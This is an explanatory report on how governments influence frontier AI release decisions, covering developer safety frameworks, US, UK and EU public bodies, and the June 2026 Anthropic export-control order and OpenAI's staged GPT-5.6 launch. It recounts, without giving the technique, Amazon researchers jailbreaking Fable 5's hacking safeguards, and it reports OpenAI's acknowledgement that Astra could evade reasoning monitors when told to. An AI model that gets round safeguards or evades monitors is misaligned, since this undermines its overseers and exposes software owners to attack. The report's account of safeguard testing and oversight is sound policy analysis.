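# Government Influence on AI Release Decisions, and How Developers Should Describe It

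## How governments can influence the release of an AI model

A company that has trained a large AI model must decide whether to release it and on what terms. Until about 2023, companies made that decision much as they would for any other software product. Governments have since taken an interest, mainly because the newest models can help users break into computer systems or make biological weapons, and officials want to know about such abilities before a model is widely available. Public bodies in the United States and Britain now test some models before release. Officials also advise developers and ask them to delay or restrict releases. In June 2026, the US government ordered one developer, Anthropic, to withdraw models.

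### What a developer decides, and how

A deployment decision has five parts: whether to release a model at all, when, to whom, with which safeguards, and whether to withdraw it later. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. A developer can change one part without changing the others. If it is worried about hacking, it may keep its launch date but open the model first to a few chosen users (a staged release), or open it to everyone with the hacking functions switched off. Outside pressure also often affects only one part. For example, an official may ask for a two-week delay, or an export rule may limit who can have access.

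The largest developers make these choices under a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them while it is still in development.

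Staff first run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well each one works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, more testing, or release on different terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may do so without waiting for the group, but the board can reverse it.

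Other developers follow the same general process, but different people make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ends in a "risk acceptance determination," in which the company may also consider whether equally capable models are already public.

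OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example of this procedure. In early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying machine. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, used monitoring that can stop a task midway, and gave only a small group of testers early access to the strongest hacking functions. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. On OpenAI's own jailbreak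 tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made Astra generally available on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, acknowledges that a model of this class could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when told to do so.

This release depended on OpenAI's own judgements that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. The company's 2025 rules called for it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and let it decide when it had done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting those rules that August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay. By that account, the company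 had already made the decision when officials learned of it.

The frameworks give governments a small role. OpenAI lists the US government, "where appropriate", as one of several sources of feedback on which dangers to track. Google says it may engage governments to inform its practices. Anthropic goes further by recommending that third parties, possibly under national regulation, eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, but its own procedure leaves the decision to its executives.

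Laws have begun to build on these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company can still change the substance of its rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

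### The public bodies

Five public bodies recur in disputes over releases, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body and the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which traditionally works on measurement and technical standards. Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, some of which take place in classified settings. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Both institutions work by agreement with developers.

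The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity policy. It gained a role in model releases through the executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up a voluntary system of early government access. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explains that, under the order, the head of the National Security Agency consults the cyber director, among others, in deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, administers a licensing law that covers software and technology as well as physical goods. It can tell an individual company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did with the chip maker Nvidia in 2022.

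The main body in Europe is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. It directly supervises general-purpose AI models, wherever their developers are based, and has been able to use enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

### Forms of government input, from weakest to strongest

Input from these bodies ranges from a laboratory result to an order with a penalty attached. The table ranks the forms by legal force.

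| Form | Who issues it | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Test finding | A testing body such as CAISI or UK AISI | There is nothing to refuse; the developer may dispute or ignore the result |
| Advice | A testing body or another expert agency | No legal penalty |
| Request | Any public body, including a president's or prime minister's office | No legal penalty, though officials may respond in other ways |
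| Contract condition | An agency that buys the model | Loss of the contract, and any costs the contract provides for |
| Order under statute | A regulator or ministry with powers under a law | Fines or other penalties, subject to appeal |
| Court order | A judge | Penalties for contempt of court |

Testing usually depends on the developer's cooperation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying ability. Evaluators don't need this cooperation when anyone can download the model, and CAISI has published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

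Advice goes beyond a test result by proposing a change to the model. When the US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, it planned to work with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The developer remains free to leave the model as it is. A request asks for something more definite, such as a delay or a release to fewer users. The best-known case is the request the US government made to OpenAI in June 2026, which the company had no legal obligation to accept.

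Contract conditions bind only developers that choose to sell to the government. In July 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to require in their contracts for language models that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral, and that the supplier pay the cost of removal if an agency ended the contract over a breach. A developer that disliked those terms could forgo the sale and release the same model to everyone else. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, judged that the US government would probably need an act of Congress to make developers obtain clearance before releasing a model, except where it attached that requirement to its own purchasing.

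A statutory order has already led a developer to withdraw a major AI product from a national market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, acting under European privacy law, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later, after making changes. The order concerned privacy, and the authority made no finding about dangerous capabilities, but it affected whether the product was available in Italy, as a withdrawal on safety grounds would have.

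The EU's AI Act now lets regulators act on AI models directly. The AI Office starts with what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, its preferred way of settling doubts. If these fail, the office can demand information, obtain access to the model for its own tests, and require measures to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to withdraw a model is effectively an order, because it is backed by a fine. The law firm WSGR gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a developer can be fined just for declining to answer an information request.

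If a company proposes measures against a serious risk during its talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this mechanism to settlements in competition cases. The Commission can also act under laws other than the AI Act. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images linked to X's AI tool Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

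Courts come last in the ranking because a judge can enforce an agency's order or strike it down. Courts can also issue orders to a developer in a private lawsuit. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order concerned evidence and did not restrict the company's releases.

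### From voluntary commitments to testing agreements

American policy has moved between these forms without settling on one. In July 2023, seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including a promise of internal and external security testing before release. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

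The order also led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These were memoranda of understanding and were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

President Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The testing agreements survived because they depended on the companies' consent. Companies also continued to report on their voluntary commitments. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its commitments that pointed to its preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group. The new administration renamed the institute, and observers expected the institute to shift from safety towards speeding up AI development. It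 still kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department confirmed that updated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place. Officials had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the terms of voluntary testing can change when the government does. NIST said the agreements were for evaluation, research, information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and mentioned no power to hold a model back. Axios noted reports from the day before the announcement that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models before release.

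The US government could therefore examine many of the leading models before their public release, but the companies still decided whether to release them. A developer then has to decide how much weight government input deserves. Legal force is a poor guide, because officials may issue an order with heavy penalties on thin evidence, or find a real danger in testing without requiring anyone to act. The developer also has to decide what to say publicly about that input, since outsiders may have no way to tell whether a delay reflects its own tests, an official's advice or an order it could not refuse.

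## Two releases in June 2026: an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases of leading AI models. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down for everyone. Later that month it asked OpenAI to open GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers before releasing it generally, and OpenAI agreed. People on every side of the debate over government influence cite these cases, although the participants still disagree about some of the facts.

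### Anthropic and the government before the order

Anthropic was at odds with the Trump administration by the spring of 2026. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, after contract talks over the military use of its models broke down. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that relations seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies, so they could fix their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. It then added about 40 more software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

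Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. In the White House's account, reported in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the episode damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with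 the June order.

The June 2 executive order called for a voluntary system in which a developer could offer the government a model for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. Agencies had not yet built that system when Anthropic released its new models a week later. But officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of the order, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

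On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to Glasswing partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The company had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that no developer could yet prevent them all.

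### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. By Herrera and Nolan's account, the government learned of it partly by chance. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about it the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

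Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next 24 hours from sources on both sides. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the following morning. An official said that the administration then spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic's executives argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems, but they did not persuade the officials.

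Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last "until further notice". The letter relied on export-control law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

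The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving American users. But export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also applied to foreign nationals living in America, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

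### What the two sides agree on and what they dispute

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards, that before sending the letter officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and that Anthropic kept them online until after the letter arrived. They disagree about how Anthropic responded to the request, what the government had accepted before the launch, and how dangerous the jailbreak was.

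David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was previously the administration's AI czar, made the best-known claim about Anthropic's response. He wrote on X on June 13 that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that officials then issued the export control "reluctantly". Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials had also called the controls a last resort. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details of the problem, only a request to remove Fable within 90 minutes.

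These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic declined to withdraw the models when officials first asked, and it argued publicly that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. But a company can decline to withdraw a model within 90 minutes and still be willing to fix it. Apart from Sacks, most of the people describing the calls are anonymous, and they contradict each other even on simple points. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. The source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

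Anthropic's side has also described the government's position before the launch in two ways. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the June 9 date several times and that they did not object. Two days later, Axios reported the company's claim that it had received "explicit approval" to deploy Fable. Explicit approval would be stronger evidence against the government than a lack of objection, but it would not settle the matter, because officials would have given it before Amazon reported its findings. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order and had released Fable knowing that a jailbreak could happen.

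The disagreement over the danger is partly technical. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

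Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside experts reached similar views. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 50 security leaders signed an open letter saying that rival models had similar abilities, according to Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models*. One signatory, Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, still thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only by a small margin.

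Fox Business described a far more serious problem, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. If that were right, Anthropic's comparison would be too narrow, because it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report and not what else a jailbroken Fable might have done. But the administration has not published technical evidence for the broader claim, and Anthropic's tests are the most specific evidence available.

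Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This was the government's stated reason, and it did not mention Amazon's findings. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. On June 18, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the order and for its technical evaluation, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

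Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

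Anthropic has reported CAISI's view of the safeguards, but not its view of the order. It said that CAISI researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later, stronger ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it seems unlikely that the order rested on a CAISI finding that Fable was poorly protected. However, CAISI may have formed its favourable view only after June 12, and officials could reasonably think that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

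### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By June 16 the talks had ended without agreement, Herrera and Nolan report. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. On June 18 an Anthropic executive said in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return within days. Several websites wrongly reported around this time that the models had returned, but both were still offline that evening.

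The first models came back on June 26. In a letter that day, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

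Fable 5 remained under the original controls, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This was presumably because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after Fable had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

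It came back with a new classifier. Classifiers are small AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request or draft reply looks dangerous. Anthropic also has them block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and it had made Fable's margin wider than any earlier model's. In the company's view, the behaviour in Amazon's report fell within this margin, so the classifiers should have blocked it, but their failure to do so did little harm.

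Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the technique from the report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic said it would try to reduce. The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not measure Fable's resistance to jailbreaks in general. Whether the change made the public safer depends on the earlier dispute about what weaker models could already do. If they could do everything in the report, users lost some convenience for little gain in safety.

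Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- **Testing before release.** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests.
- **Information about misuse.** It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. They will also see its threat reports before publication.
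- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on priorities shared with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and other developers on voluntary security and testing standards for the whole industry.

Anthropic said that these reflected both existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's June 30 letter tied the end of the controls to similar promises. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's cooperation had been voluntary before June, but Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed.

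The company also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might have narrowed the June dispute, since Anthropic and the administration had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's finding was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model.

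### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. These talks began before the order to Anthropic.

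The National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to begin its release with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman spoke to Lutnick on June 24. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. On June 25, The Information reported that Altman had sent employees a memo about the limited release, in which he said it was "not our preferred long term model".

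The administration cited security concerns in its request, which it made while still building its system for testing new models. Axios's source said that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws. But Sol did not build a complete working attack on its own in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. OpenAI therefore rated its hacking ability High rather than Critical in the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards.

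On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios reported that the government had approved each one. But OpenAI said that it shared the names and the government gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company also described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

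OpenAI might have staged the release even without the government's request. Axios reported that the company had thought this might be necessary, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group because of the government's request. It also wrote that its tests could not capture every way of misusing the model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. The government's influence is therefore clearest in how few customers got access and who they were. It is harder to say how much the request delayed the general release.

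During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the review. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and late that night the company announced a launch for July 9. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Only a week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had approved Fable 5. The two statements are legally compatible, because Anthropic needed a licence and OpenAI did not, but outsiders could easily think both companies had been waiting for permission.

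OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began and about as soon as Altman had hoped in his memo. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and that he praised the government's technical ability. In the remarks Axios quoted, he did not say what the changes were or whether they affected the model, its safeguards or the release plan, so it is difficult to judge what the review achieved. Anthropic, by comparison, described a particular change, what it blocked and its drawbacks for users.

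### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding direction under export-control law, with criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices, with no legal penalty for refusing |
| **Notice** | 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at Anthropic; an official described hours of talks earlier that day. The letter followed the same afternoon | About a month of previews for officials before the launch, though OpenAI did not expect such tight limits |
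| **Stated reason** | Risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models; officials also pointed to the jailbreak in Amazon's report | Security concerns about a model with "Mythos-like" capability, while the testing framework was unfinished |
| **Scope** | All foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States; in practice, every user | All customers except about 20 companies at first |
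| **Duration** | Controls from June 12 to June 30; Mythos 5 partly back on June 26, Fable 5 on July 1 | Limited preview from June 26 to July 9 |
| **What changed in the product** | A new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and raises more false alarms | "Many changes", according to Altman, who did not specify them in the quoted remarks |

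## The view that the developer should decide, with government as adviser

In June 2026 US officials overrode one developer's judgement about a release and narrowed another's launch. Some people think neither should be normal, and that developers should make decisions about deployment with public bodies as expert advisers. A developer would show officials a new model early, change its plans if their findings were convincing, and weigh any government request only by the evidence behind it. The Trump administration wrote much of this position into an executive order on June 2, ten days before it ordered Anthropic to restrict its models.

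### Why the developer should decide

The developer trained the model, ran most of the tests on it and built its safeguards, so it usually knows better than anyone else what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer's safeguards, and the way it tests them, determine whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If so, the useful question about a release is often what to change in the model, and the people who can change it work for the developer. The dispute over Fable 5 fits this argument, because officials could take the model out of use, but Anthropic's engineers built the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

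The developer is also answerable for the result, because people harmed by a carelessly released model can sue the company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a company should answer for harm that results from its failure to take "reasonable care", and that obeying AI legislation should not shield it from such claims. Officials who clear or block a model don't face comparable liability. Joint decisions could also make it less clear who is responsible, because a company that released a dangerous model with official consent could point to that consent.

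Governments know things that a company cannot learn by studying its own model. A developer can show that a model finds flaws in web browsers, but intelligence agencies are better placed to judge which states or criminal groups would use that ability, which networks they would attack, and how long the owners of those networks would need to repair them. Supporters of this view want officials to share that knowledge before a launch, while the developer can still act on it.

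Supporters also argue that voluntary cooperation can keep up with the technology better than legislation. An agency and a developer can change the terms of testing as soon as both agree, as CAISI and its partners did when they renegotiated their older agreements. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that early policy measures were "at least a year out of step" with progress in AI. But he did not conclude that governments should do without legislation, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models along with the essay. Slow lawmaking can be as much a reason to start on a law sooner as to rely on voluntary arrangements.

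The administration made its case in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which accompanied the June order. It contrasted its approach with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and said government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". It also acknowledged that more capable models raise national security problems that companies and agencies need to address together.

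### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump had been about to sign a more demanding version. On May 22 Politico published a draft that proposed a 90-day window for government access to the most capable models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), Trump held off after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, and the final text cut the window to 30 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that the White House had already invited leading AI executives to the signing, and describes the shelved draft as nearly identical to the final order. Trump signed the final order less than two weeks after the postponed ceremony, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

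Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the part that concerns releases. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, 60 days to prepare a test and a voluntary framework around it.

Agencies must first "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed that threshold, after consulting other officials. The order deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make pathogens.

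A developer that thinks its model may pass the threshold can ask the government to check during development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Agencies must agree to rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider leaks, because the model is one of the developer's most valuable assets.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though press summaries often describe them as a period before public release, which is later. A developer that wants to open a model to selected companies on September 1 could give the government access from August 2, and the public launch could follow weeks or months after September 1. The order sets no minimum for government access and no length for the trusted-partner stage, so the total delay could be much shorter or much longer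 than 30 days.

The developer can then "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" that will get the model before everyone else, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the same aim. Another part of the order set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, so officials would have practical uses for early access to a model. Section 3 has no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government about a partner.

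It also has no rule for what happens if the tests go badly. Officials who found an alarming ability could tell the developer, but they could not use section 3 to stop the release. The section's final clause is the clearest official statement of the view that the developer decides. Under that clause, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

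The clause covers only what "this section" authorises, a limit that the fact sheet's summary left out. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department's June 12 order to Anthropic relied on export-control law, so it did not contradict the text of the clause, although it had much the same effect as a licensing requirement. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise in section 3.

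Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, advise developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. They note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. They also think the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

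Secrecy complicates government's role as adviser. Agencies share their classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that its model passed the threshold without learning how the agencies reached that result. The executive deciding on release is supposed to weigh the evidence, but would have only the agencies' conclusion.

### The framework the White House did not publish

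The 60-day deadline was August 1. The following Monday, a White House official said the framework had been completed on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

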